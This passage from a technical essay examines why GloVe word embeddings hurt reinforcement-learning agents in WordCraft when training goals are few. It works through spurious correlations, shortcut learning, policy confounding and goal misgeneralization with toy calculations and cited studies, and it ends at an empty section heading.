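Each row removes one property from the row above. The key comparison is between GloVe and shuffled GloVe, a control that the WordCraft code already includes.

If true GloVe does worse than shuffled GloVe at 10%, accurate information about words hurts performance, as the hypothesis suggests. If it does better, that information still helps, and GloVe came last only because classes help more. If the two do about equally badly, the cause may be how the vectors are arranged. For example, they may share common directions or form tight clusters, which could make training harder whatever the words mean. Matched random vectors would test this, since they have the same average length and spread but not the clusters. The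 experiment would need several shuffles, because a single one might happen to put useful words together.

The same agents should also train with classes. Adding classes didn't improve the GloVe agent's final performance with 80% of the goals, but it might make a large difference with 10%. If the GloVe agent then performed well, that would suggest that it could ignore misleading details in the vectors once it had better information. If it still performed poorly, the details would be harmful even when better information was available.

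All the agents should be tuned equally, by trying the same learning rates and stopping times for each agent and each amount of training data. The choice between these settings should be made on a separate set of goals, used in neither training nor the final test. If GloVe's disadvantage disappeared, the original result would be mostly due to the settings. Recording the training rewards would also show whether the agent had overfitted or had failed to learn.

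The results from two training sizes establish only that the ranking of GloVe and the class agents changes somewhere between 70 and 560 goals. Training on 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the goals would narrow this range, with the same 140 test goals each time and several different draws of training goals at each size. A gradual decline for GloVe as the goals become fewer would be more convincing than a single bad result at 10%. Another experiment could separate the effect of the number of goals from that of the number of recipes by comparing training on 70 goals with about five recipes each to training on 350 goals with one recipe each. The total number of recipes would be about the same, so any difference in the results would come from the variety of goals.

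None of these comparisons would identify the correlation that misled the agent. To find it, a researcher could look for a feature of the GloVe vectors that predicts the right ingredients for the 70 training goals but not for the others. If the feature were closeness to "kitchen", the researcher would then build two sets of test tasks, one in which the right ingredients are close to "kitchen" and one in which the distractors are. An agent that relies on this feature should do well on the first set and badly on the second, and its wrong picks should mostly be words close to "kitchen".

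## How can accurate knowledge about words lead to a spurious correlation?

GloVe embeddings can represent every word in WordCraft accurately and still lead an agent to choose the wrong ingredients, because the wrong similarities between words can look useful when there are few training goals.

Höpner and colleagues suggested that a spurious correlation caused GloVe's fall to last place, but they didn't work through the steps. Simple algebra supports most of the steps but also reveals a problem. A chance pattern in the training data normally reduces an agent's performance to the level of guessing, and something else is needed to make it do worse than an agent with no knowledge of words.

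### How a lesson about one word reaches another

The simplest policy gives a word x the score v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the word's embedding and v is a list of weights that starts at zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives the training step for a program that sorts examples into two classes. Each step changes the weights by a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and by a factor that shrinks as the program gets that example right.

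Reinforcement learning has the same structure here. If the agent picks word i and earns a reward, the weights move in the direction

φ(x_i) − Σ_j π(j) φ(x_j)

This is the embedding of the picked word minus the average embedding of everything on the table, weighted by how likely the agent was to pick each thing. So however long training lasts, v remains a sum of the embeddings of training words, each multiplied by some number α_i. Roughly speaking, α_i is positive if picking word i paid off and negative if other picks paid off instead. The score of a new word z is then

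score(z) = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i)·φ(z)

This sum has no term specific to z, so what the agent has learned affects z's score only through z's similarity to the words seen in training. Suppose that after training, "water" has α = 1 and "moon" has α = −0.5. If "rain" has a dot product of 0.7 with "water" and 0.3 with "moon", its score is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55.

With random embeddings, each dot product is close to zero, but the sum can be larger. With 70 training words, α values of 1 or −1, and vectors of 300 numbers, the score of a new word is typically about 0.5 above or below zero. The sign of that score is random, so the agent can only guess when it sees a new word.

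With GloVe, far more of the score learned for one word carries over to related words than with random embeddings, whether or not this is justified. If "water" earned rewards because the recipes needed a liquid, a higher score for "rain" makes sense. But if the right ingredients in training all happened to be kitchen words, the same arithmetic also raises the score for "oven".

Real policy networks aren't linear, but very wide ones learn approximately according to a similar formula, with a different measure of similarity in place of the dot product. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. For a common type of two-layer network (ReLU) and vectors of length 1, a dot product of 0.7 becomes a similarity of 0.75, and a dot product of zero becomes 0.32. The similarity of 0.32 doesn't help an agent with random embeddings, because it raises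 or lowers the scores of all new words by about the same amount.

### How often does a small sample produce a coincidence?

Suppose every word has 300 yes/no features, such as "is a kitchen word", and each is an independent coin flip with no connection to reward. The agent trains on n words, each of which is either right or wrong. The probability that a given feature is "yes" for all the right words and "no" for all the wrong ones is 2^(−n). A feature that is exactly reversed is just as convenient, since the agent can give it a negative weight. The expected number of features that match or exactly reverse the labels is therefore

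300 · 2^(1−n)

For 8 words this is about 2.3, with a 90% chance of at least one such feature. For 64 words it is about 3·10^(−17), so perfect coincidences disappear very quickly as the sample grows.

As the number of words grows, features that match most of the labels by chance remain common for longer than features that match all of them. With 70 words, about seven of the 300 features will match or reverse the labels on at least 45 words, or 64%. With 560 words, the expected number of features that do so at the same rate is less than one in a hundred million. The two WordCraft experiments had 70 and 560 training goals, although a goal is more complicated than a word with a label.

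Real GloVe dimensions are correlated decimal numbers rather than independent binary features, and a policy can combine them. If no training word's vector is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible for up to 300 words, then for any set of scores, some v gives the words those scores. Some rule will therefore always fit the training words, whether or not it makes sense. The correlation between dimensions reduces the risk, because 300 correlated features offer fewer separate chances for a coincidence. A property like "kitchen" is a direction in the space rather than a single dimension, since rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

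The coin-flip example shows why having few training words is risky, but not how many misleading features a GloVe agent encountered. It also applies to random embeddings, because 70 random vectors of 300 numbers can fit any scores too. Many rules fit the scores, and what matters is which one the agent learns.

### Why does the more prominent feature win?

Suppose a word has two features, a useful one of size a and an accidental one of size b. In training they always agree, so every right word has the vector (a, b) and every wrong word has (−a, −b). The agent should give right words a score of 1 and wrong words a score of −1, which requires weights w₁ and w₂ with

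w₁a + w₂b = 1

The weights (1/a, 0) use only the useful feature, and (0, 1/b) only the accidental one. Both fit the training words perfectly. But training from zero adds up multiples of (a, b), so it arrives at

w = (a, b) / (a² + b²)

which is also the solution with the smallest weights. Now give this agent a new word whose useful feature is right and whose accidental feature points the other way, so that its vector is (a, −b). Its score is

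(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

| Size of useful feature | Size of accidental feature | Score of the new word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 |

The correct score is 1 in every row. When the accidental feature is twice as large as the useful one, the agent gives a correct word a score of −0.6 and rejects it. Training favoured the accidental feature only because of its size.

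A property is prominent in a GloVe vector if it strongly influences which words appear near each other in billions of words of text. A prominent property isn't necessarily useful in a game. Topic is probably one of the most prominent properties, since GloVe captures relatedness better than similarity. That often helps in WordCraft, but it also makes a coincidental pattern in topic, such as a run of kitchen words, easier to learn than a subtler property, such as whether a thing is liquid.

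More training on the same words doesn't stop the agent from relying on the accidental feature, but training on an exception does. If the agent trains on even one right word with the vector (a, −b), the only weights that fit are (1/a, 0), which give the accidental feature a weight of zero.

But learning from exceptions can be very slow. Nagarajan and colleagues studied a version of this example with four kinds of training point, including some on which the features disagree. The program's earliest steps follow the raw correlation. If the accidental feature has size B and the correct sign in 90% of the examples, the first step increases its weight in proportion to 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the program's errors shrink. The reliance on the accidental feature falls roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training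 time, for example from 10,000 steps to 100 million.

Exceptions help even less if the program can memorise them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always gave the right answer. Another was ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The classifier got every training example right by relying mostly on the large number and using the noise to memorise the hundred or so exceptions. On test data where the large number was right only 10% of the time, the classifier scored below 40%.

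Training favoured memorising because it allowed smaller weights. A small weight on a large feature is enough to get most of the examples right, and small weights on a long vector of noise can pick out the few that remain. A GloVe vector also contains many details specific to its word, which an agent could use in the same way.

### Which features do networks prefer?

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's failures are cases of "shortcut learning", in which a network solves its training task using features that fail elsewhere. But *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* (Murali, Puli and colleagues) points out that not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut. A network may be able to use any of several features, and researchers have tested which ones it uses.

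Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which two properties, such as colour and shape, were each enough to determine the answer. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Before training, a simple linear classifier could already read colour from the network most easily, then shape, then texture. Training sometimes made the less favoured property harder to read than it had been at the start.

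A further experiment used lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a linear model could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which required combining several inputs. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the correct answer only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard one. Something similar probably happens with words, because the embedding determines before training starts which properties are easy to extract.

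Hermann and colleagues later called these two qualities predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in training, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature. The researchers varied the two separately and found that networks can rely more on a less predictive feature if it is available enough. The effect grew with the number of layers. It also appeared with images of birds, where networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the background less available, for example by removing its colour, improved their accuracy on birds in front of misleading backgrounds.

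Their finding that linear models had almost no bias towards the more available feature seems to contradict the example above, but the training data was different. They used 3,200 examples, and their settings imply that the two features pointed to different answers in more than a tenth of them. The examples also contained no noise that a linear model could use to memorise these exceptions. With hundreds of exceptions that it cannot memorise, a linear model learns the right balance between the two features. The agent in the two-feature example saw no exceptions, and the classifier that Puli and colleagues trained could memorise the ones it saw.

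Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but their definition of bias is different and concerns how the predictions change when one feature is rescaled. The linear solution in their proof still gives a larger weight to a larger feature, as in the example.

More recent work connects these preferences to the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for each example because its predictions are imperfect. With N examples, the total is L + N·D. A crude rule has a small L and a large D, so it wins when N is small. A more complex but more accurate rule takes over when N exceeds

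N* = (L_accurate − L_crude) / (D_crude − D_accurate)

To use made-up numbers, if the accurate rule takes 200 more bits to write down but saves half a bit per example, a learner would switch to it at 400 examples. It would use the crude rule with 70 examples and the accurate one with 560.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5, and its colour was a simple but unreliable clue. With few images the networks used colour, and with more they switched to shape. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. In some versions, still more data made the networks less robust, because it became worthwhile to memorise complicated watermarks that predicted the answer only in training.

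This theory roughly fits GloVe's reversal, but it also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes robust rules easier to learn, so a network should need fewer examples to find them. GloVe should then help most when data is scarce. However, GloVe makes every rule about word meaning easier to learn, including the accidental ones. "Pick kitchen words" is a short rule for an agent with GloVe, but a long list of separate words for an agent with random embeddings. Whether robust or accidental rules benefit more will depend on the game and the training goals, and nobody has measured this in WordCraft.

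### When can GloVe do worse than random vectors?

So far, the argument explains why GloVe might stop helping, but not why it would do harm. In the earlier example, the agent relies on an accidental feature twice as large as the useful one. If the accidental feature has no connection to reward in the test, the agent accepts or rejects new words correctly 50% of the time. An agent with random embeddings also gets 50%, so the spurious correlation does not make the GloVe agent perform worse than the random one.

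The agent does even better if it has to choose between a right word and a wrong one, as in WordCraft. In half of such pairs, the accidental feature is the same for both words, so the agent chooses by the useful feature. In another quarter, both features favour the right word. The agent chooses wrongly only in the remaining quarter, so it scores 75%.

For GloVe to do worse than random embeddings, one of two other things must happen.

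The correlation can reverse in the test. If kitchen words were right in training but are mostly wrong in the test, an agent that prefers them does worse than guessing. Puli and colleagues got their score of below 40% by changing how often the large feature was right, from 90% in training to 10% in the test. Nagarajan and colleagues reversed the correlation completely in some of their tests.

But a random split of WordCraft's goals shouldn't reverse the correlation much. Suppose half of the 700 possible goals have some feature, and by bad luck 80% of the 70 training goals have it. Then 294 of the other 630 goals, or 47%, have it too, so among those goals the correlation almost vanishes and reverses only slightly.

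The more likely possibility is that the accidental rule displaces a rule that would have worked on new goals. In a constructed example, two agents each choose between two things. The agent with random embeddings and classes learns a rule about classes that is right for 65% of new goals. The GloVe agent could have learned an equally good rule, but it instead relies on an accidental feature that solves all its training goals and is right for 50% of new ones, the same as guessing. Its accuracy on new goals is therefore 15 percentage points lower, even though its information about words is accurate.

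To extend the example, suppose the GloVe agent sometimes relies on useful similarities, which make it right 80% of the time, and otherwise on accidental ones. If it relies on useful similarities for 90% of its choices, it scores 77% and beats the class agent. If that share falls to 20%, it scores 56% and loses. The two agents tie when the share is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same GloVe vectors can be the best source of knowledge with many goals and a poor one with few.

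An agent can fail to learn a good rule when an accidental feature already solves the training goals, because little training signal is left. When the agent picks one of two objects on a table, the size of the training step after a reward is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability of the rewarded pick. As π rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the steps become fifty times smaller. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in image networks. Once they start to learn from a few coarse features, they get too little training signal to learn the fine-grained ones, even though those predict the answer better.

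The displaced information may not be lost entirely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a picture of a digit to a picture of a car or truck. Either half was enough to give the answer. Replacing the vehicle made no difference to the trained networks' predictions. Yet the 2026 paper found that a network reduced to its most important components did respond to the vehicle. A GloVe agent might similarly have learned something useful about its goals without acting on it.

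In Höpner and colleagues' toy task, random vectors that worked only in training displaced a rule that would have carried over to the test. The agent received each state's own random vector along with vectors for its classes. In one version of the task, the lowest level of classes was useless because each class contained only a single state. An agent that added up the scores from all levels relied too much on the states' own vectors. Those vectors were new in the test, so the agent chose wrong actions.

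### Can random vectors win without classes?

They can in principle, because the agent can fall back on a general preference for ingredients that appear in many recipes, such as "human" and "water". Suppose the score of thing i for goal g has two parts:

score = x_g · M x_i + v · x_i

The first term depends on the goal. The second term, the general preference, carries over to new goals with either kind of embedding because the ingredients keep the vectors they had in training.

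The two agents differ in the goal-specific term. With random embeddings, this term is mostly weak noise for a new goal, so the general preference has a good chance of determining what the agent does. With GloVe, the new goal resembles some of the training goals, and the agent applies what it learned about them at close to full strength. It does much better than the random agent if what it learned is right, but if it learned coincidences, they can outweigh the general preference and make it do worse.

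GloVe agents did much better than plain random ones when they trained on 80% of the goals, so the lessons that carried over must have been mostly right. Those lessons would have to become much less reliable with a tenth of the goals to explain the reversal, and there are two reasons to expect this.

When the agent trains on few goals, they often don't include the ones most similar to a new goal. Suppose a new goal has three close relatives with similar recipes, as "helicopter" might have "airplane" and two others. If the agent trains on 80% of the goals, the chance that at least one of the three is among them is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. If it trains on 10%, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. In the other 73% of cases, the agent still applies lessons from the most similar goals it trained on, but these are more distant relatives. It might apply what it learned about making a kite, and look for wind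 and paper. Jiang and colleagues expected GloVe to help if things with similar meanings have similar uses, which is less likely to hold for distant relatives than for close ones.

The agent also has less need to find rules that several goals share. If each vector has 300 numbers, the matrix M has 300 × 300 = 90,000 values. With about five recipes per goal and two ingredients per recipe, 70 goals provide only about 700 correct pairs of goal and ingredient. This comparison can't by itself explain the reversal, because 560 goals provide only about 5,600 pairs, still far fewer than 90,000.

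However, the number of goals affects what M can do. M converts each goal's vector into a set of preferences among ingredients. As long as the goal vectors are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, M can give each goal preferences unrelated to those of any other goal. At most 300 vectors of 300 numbers can be independent. So with 70 goals, the simplified agent can treat each goal as a separate case. With 560, the preferences for at least 260 goals must follow from the rest, so the agent has to find patterns that many goals share, and such patterns are more likely to hold for new goals. A real policy network has more layers and can memorise more than M can, so the change is probably more gradual.

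Random embeddings give M the same freedom, and the agent that uses them can memorise its 70 goals just as well. But little of what it memorises affects its choices for new goals.

If this account is right, strong similarities between word vectors cause the harm, whether or not they are accurate. GloVe vectors shuffled among the words should then do at least as badly as the true ones, because what is learned about one word carries over just as strongly to unrelated words. The true vectors could do worse only if real meanings produce more misleading patterns than arbitrary ones. This could happen, for example, if many of the training goals are dishes, whose ingredients lie close together in GloVe's space but not after shuffling.

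## Is the problem particular to reinforcement learning?

The problem is not particular to reinforcement learning, because spurious correlations also mislead programs that learn from labelled examples. But experiments in supervised learning usually find that pretrained embeddings help most when labelled examples are scarce, the opposite of what happened in WordCraft.

### Word vectors and the amount of labelled data

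In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) compared random vectors with GloVe and with BERT, a 2018 language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They kept all the vectors frozen and trained on 15 language tasks, using each task's full training set and random subsets as small as 1/256 of it. They searched for the best learning rate for each kind of vector at each training set size.

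The table gives the scores for six of the tasks after training on all the data. The last two columns give the smallest tested share of the data at which BERT still beat the other vectors.

| Task | BERT | GloVe | Random | Share BERT needed to beat GloVe | Share BERT needed to beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling names (CoNLL) | 94.8 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Sentiment of phrases (MPQA) | 89.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 | All | 1/16 |
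| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 91.6 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 78.8 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| The same question, smaller dataset (RTE) | 61.0 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 1/64 | All |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 51.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 1/256 | 1/64 |

GloVe beat random vectors on 13 of the 15 tasks, by 1.5 to 9.3 points, and lost on RTE and CoLA. With more training data, the scores for both GloVe and random vectors rose quickly, and their gap to BERT often shrank. So BERT's pretraining helped most when training data was scarce. The evidence that this is also true of GloVe is weaker, since on many tasks it performed about as well as random vectors no matter how much data there was.

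González-Gutiérrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Text Representations under Tight Annotation Budgets*, give a clearer answer for GloVe. They trained a simple classifier on 100 to 1,000 texts, using either the average GloVe vector of each text or a count of its words. Averaged over four datasets, the classifier scored 0.57 with GloVe and 0.45 with word counts. When trained on the full datasets, which ranged from tens of thousands of texts to about two million, the same classifier gained almost nothing from pretrained vectors, though these came from BERT instead of GloVe. It scored 0.89 on film reviews with either BERT or word counts, and on Wikipedia comments it scored 0.61 with BERT and 0.66 with word counts.

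To explain the advantage, they group the texts into clusters of similar vectors and check whether the texts in a cluster share a label. If they do, a few labelled examples per cluster are enough. GloVe scored higher than word counts on this measure on all four datasets, which means that texts with similar GloVe vectors more consistently shared the label the task required.

Fine-tuning can also make up for poor starting vectors. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022) covers tasks such as judging how well a noun suits a role in a sentence. It reports that frozen GloVe vectors did much better than frozen random ones, but that fine-tuning on 1% of the training data closed the gap almost completely. This can only work for words that occur in that 1%.

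### The same similarity can help or hurt

Arora and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why random vectors catch up. Suppose each word has a correct value, such as how positive it is, and the learner gets m noisy measurements of every word. Before any measurements, the learner expects words with similar vectors to have similar values. Its best estimate is then

estimate = K (K + (σ²/m) I)⁻¹ × (average measurement)

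where K is the table of similarities between words, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. As m grows, the σ²/m term vanishes, K cancels out, and the estimate depends only on the measurements.

This argument depends on the pretrained similarities being right for the task. The same formula shows what happens when they are wrong. Suppose a right word and a wrong word have a similarity of 0.9 in GloVe and 0 in random vectors, and σ² is 1. Suppose also that the measurements average to the correct values, which are 1 for the right word and −1 for the wrong one. The table shows the estimate for the right word, which should be 1.

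| Measurements per word | Other word also right: GloVe | Other word also right: random | Other word wrong: GloVe | Other word wrong: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With one measurement, GloVe's similarity helps a little if both words are right and does a lot of harm if only one is. With a hundred, it has little effect in either case. Scarce data therefore increases both the benefit and the harm of pretrained vectors. Supervised experiments mostly show the benefit, presumably because words that are close in GloVe usually have similar effects on a text's topic or tone. In WordCraft, egg and milk are close, but only egg makes pasta when combined with flour.

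More practice doesn't help with a word that never occurs in training. If the word has a similarity of 0.9 to a single training word, its estimated value approaches 0.9 times the training word's value as m grows. An agent that plays 70 goals thousands of times each has the same problem with a new goal.

### Are the test examples really new?

Most of these supervised experiments draw training and test examples from the same source. Arora and colleagues, for example, trained on random subsets of a standard training set and tested on the matching validation set. A link between a word and a label in the training data will therefore usually hold in the test data, so relying on it does little harm.

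Drawing the training and test sets from one pool can't fully explain the difference, because a random split of WordCraft's goals does that too. A hundred film reviews contain thousands of different words, and a new review mixes many of them, so mistakes about a few tend to cancel out. An agent trained on 70 goals, however, has seen only 70 vectors in the goal position. A new goal puts an unfamiliar vector there, and one wrong pick loses the whole reward.

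In one test, Arora and colleagues trained on MNLI but tested on different data, a set of 550 sentence pairs that experts had chosen to cover particular features of language. GloVe had beaten random vectors by 5.1 points on MNLI itself, but on these pairs random vectors scored 0.475 and GloVe 0.465, which is a tie on a test of this size.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons why a model can fail on new data. The new data may contain something absent from the training data, such as photos taken at night when all the training photos were taken by day. Or the new data may contain nothing unfamiliar, but the training data was biased, for example because most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. The paper argues that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with bias.

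Their proof concerns a linear classifier that starts from weights w_init, which may come from pretraining. If the training examples cover only some of the directions in the input space, training ends at

w = w* + (the part of w_init at right angles to all the training examples)

where w* depends only on the training data. Pretraining therefore determines what the classifier does in directions that the training examples never vary. In the directions they do vary, the data decides everything, including any bias. Seventy examples can cover at most 70 of 300 directions, so pretraining has plenty of room to help, but it can't correct a false lesson in those 70.

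Experiments on images agreed with the theory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted training photos so that the colour correlated with the correct label, then broke that link in the test photos. Pretrained models were no more robust to this change than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on photos like those in training. The pretrained models were much more robust when the test photos had a tint that never occurred in training, or were upside down. In another experiment, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced photos of faces was more robust at recognising hair colour than one fine-tuned on all of a large, biased dataset.

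A WordCraft agent receives GloVe vectors as inputs, not as starting weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The distinction still fits the results, because GloVe helps the agent with unfamiliar goals, but the agent can't learn from the vectors that the right ingredients in training were all kitchen words only by coincidence.

The problem also occurs in language models trained on labelled text. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that pretraining improved accuracy on test sets designed so that spurious correlations no longer hold, but much more on some datasets than on others. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, found that spurious correlations can move the vectors of unrelated words closer together during training.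 GloVe's fall to last place also has a counterpart in supervised learning. *LEVI* (2024) argues that a fine-tuned model can generalise worse than one trained from scratch when the pretrained model and the new training data both contain misleading features.

### An agent produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning adds a source of spurious correlations that supervised learning lacks. An agent's experience depends on its actions, whereas a labelled dataset stays the same during training. As its policy improves, the agent keeps taking the same paths, and features that happen to occur together on those paths start to look related. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

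In one of Suau and colleagues' mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to, because its location shows which goal is correct. The researchers then tested the agent in a version with ice in the middle, which made it slide from one path to the other, and it often went to the wrong goal.

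They define the problem by comparing two rewards. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the network uses, here the location. Policy confounding occurs if, for some state and action a,

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in what happens next. On the left is the reward when the agent arrives by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that someone puts the agent in that location, whatever happened before. At the green goal, the left side is always +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

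The correlation gets stronger as the agent gets better. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated this for a corridor in which the agent has to fetch a key and then open a door. An agent that took the best action half the time had the key on 83% of its visits to the cell next to the door. An agent that took the best action 90% of the time had the key on 99.9% of its visits, so it had almost no experience of being there without it.

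More varied experience helped in several experiments. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, which learns only from its latest policy, and with DQN, which also reuses stored experience. PPO agents got worse in the altered mazes once they settled on a path. DQN agents that stored their last 100,000 steps kept working, but those that stored only 10,000 got worse in the maze with ice. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones solved the problem in that maze but not in the corridor with the key.

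Another remedy is to train on the advantage, which is the expected reward of an action minus the average for that situation. For an agent that nearly always has the key, opening the door with the key has an advantage of 0.006, while trying to open it without the key has an advantage of −0.994. Rare failures therefore change the policy far more than routine successes do. Agents trained this way did well in the altered versions of all three mazes that Suau used. However, most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch of data, and this removed the benefit in the key corridor.

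Only a little policy confounding seems possible in WordCraft, because the agent makes just two picks. The program chooses the goal and the things on the table, so the agent controls only one part of the state, what it has already picked up. If it picks "bird" first only when the goal is "airplane", it can learn to follow "bird" with "metal" and ignore the goal. It would then make the same second pick for a new goal that also starts with a bird. Nobody seems to have tested this. An agent with random embeddings could form the same habit, so policy confounding alone wouldn't explain why GloVe came last.

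### Can extra exploration remove the accident?

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, tested whether an agent generalises better if it also learns about parts of its training tasks that it doesn't need. Their agent crosses four connected rooms to reach a goal. They trained it on 200 arrangements of doorways, goals and starting positions and tested it on 200 others with new combinations of doorways and goal.

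They added a small share of random moves to a DQN agent's stored experience. Across 20 runs, the agent performed about as well in the training arrangements and slightly better in new ones. But its value error rose, meaning that its predictions of future reward in the training arrangements were less accurate.

The error comes from the way DQN learns. After a move that earns reward r and leads to state s′, it adjusts its prediction for that move towards

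r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s′, a′) is its own prediction for action a′ in the next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A random move often leads somewhere the agent rarely goes. Its prediction there is little better than a guess, and the guess becomes part of what it learns.

Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried a method called Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to reach the goal from wherever it has ended up, and learns only from this second part. This produced a lower value error and much better results in new arrangements. An agent that explored throughout training saw more of the possible moves but had a higher value error and generalised less well. The comparison doesn't prove that accurate predictions caused the improvement, since the methods also differ in other ways.

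A smaller example shows why extra states can help. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting point has its own background colour, so the agent can choose its direction from the colour alone. An ordinary PPO agent learned all four tasks perfectly but failed on a white background. If the agent also visits the other ends of the cross during each task, it sees every colour with every direction, so colour no longer predicts which way to go.

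In WordCraft, only other goals can expose an accidental pattern in the right ingredients. Exploring more in a single-combination task shows the agent more wrong picks for the same goal, but the right ingredients stay the same.

### Agents that followed the wrong colour

Two studies of agents in simulated buildings and mazes show more directly how a policy behaves when it relies on the wrong cue. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024), Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers trained an agent to find objects such as a fridge or a bed in 20 simulated houses. Every kitchen had red walls, every bedroom green and every living room blue. The agent processed what it saw with a frozen version of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their descriptions.

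The agent found its target 68% of the time in new houses with the same colours. When Hoftijzer and colleagues changed the walls of the target's room, its success rate fell to 30%. It did worst when another room had the colour it had learned to look for. When the living room walls were the bedroom's green, for example, it went to the living room to look for the bed and gave up without searching the rest of the house.

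CLIP had represented the colours correctly, but the policy had learned to use them wrongly. Höpner and colleagues suspected the same kind of failure in the GloVe agent. The experiment didn't compare CLIP with an untrained image network, though, so it doesn't show whether pretraining made the agent more or less likely to rely on colour.

Hoftijzer and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly altering the image vectors during training, for instance by adding the difference between CLIP's vectors for the phrases "blue wall" and "red wall". When the wall colour was new, the success rate of a second version of the agent fell from 45% to 14% without these alterations and from 39% to 30% with them. The method requires someone to know which cue is misleading, and it made the agent slightly worse in houses with the usual colours.

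Whether an agent learns the wrong cue may also be a matter of luck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes. In their basic experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. They repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and its training mazes.

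When the line was red, most agents chose the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem. This is probably because digital images store yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red part or its green part, and nothing in training favours one over the other. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black and offered a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

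Most of these agents were equally good at their original task, so training scores could not have shown the difference. Some preferences were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated competently.

Random seeds also matter in supervised learning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66.2%.

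### How much can five runs show?

Höpner and colleagues averaged the results of their 10% experiment over five runs per agent. Five would be plenty if each run gave nearly the same result, but may be too few if an agent learns to rely on different cues in different runs.

Suppose two kinds of agent are equally good. In each run, an agent has an even chance of finding a useful cue, which gives 60% success on new goals, or a misleading one, which gives 20%. Both kinds average 40% in the long run, but with five runs each, their averages will differ by 16 percentage points or more in 34% of comparisons. With 100 runs each, the typical difference is about 3 points.

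A failure can also be absent from all five runs. If one run in five goes wrong on average, the chance of seeing no failures in five runs is 33%. If one in 500 goes wrong, as with the rarest agents in the mazes, that chance is 99%.

Five runs can still be convincing if every run of one agent scores below every run of the other. Publishing the score of every run lets readers check for this. If the runs fall into two groups, an average curve can show a middling score that no single run achieved. Tests of GloVe on few goals should therefore use many more runs.

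### Which representations led to success?

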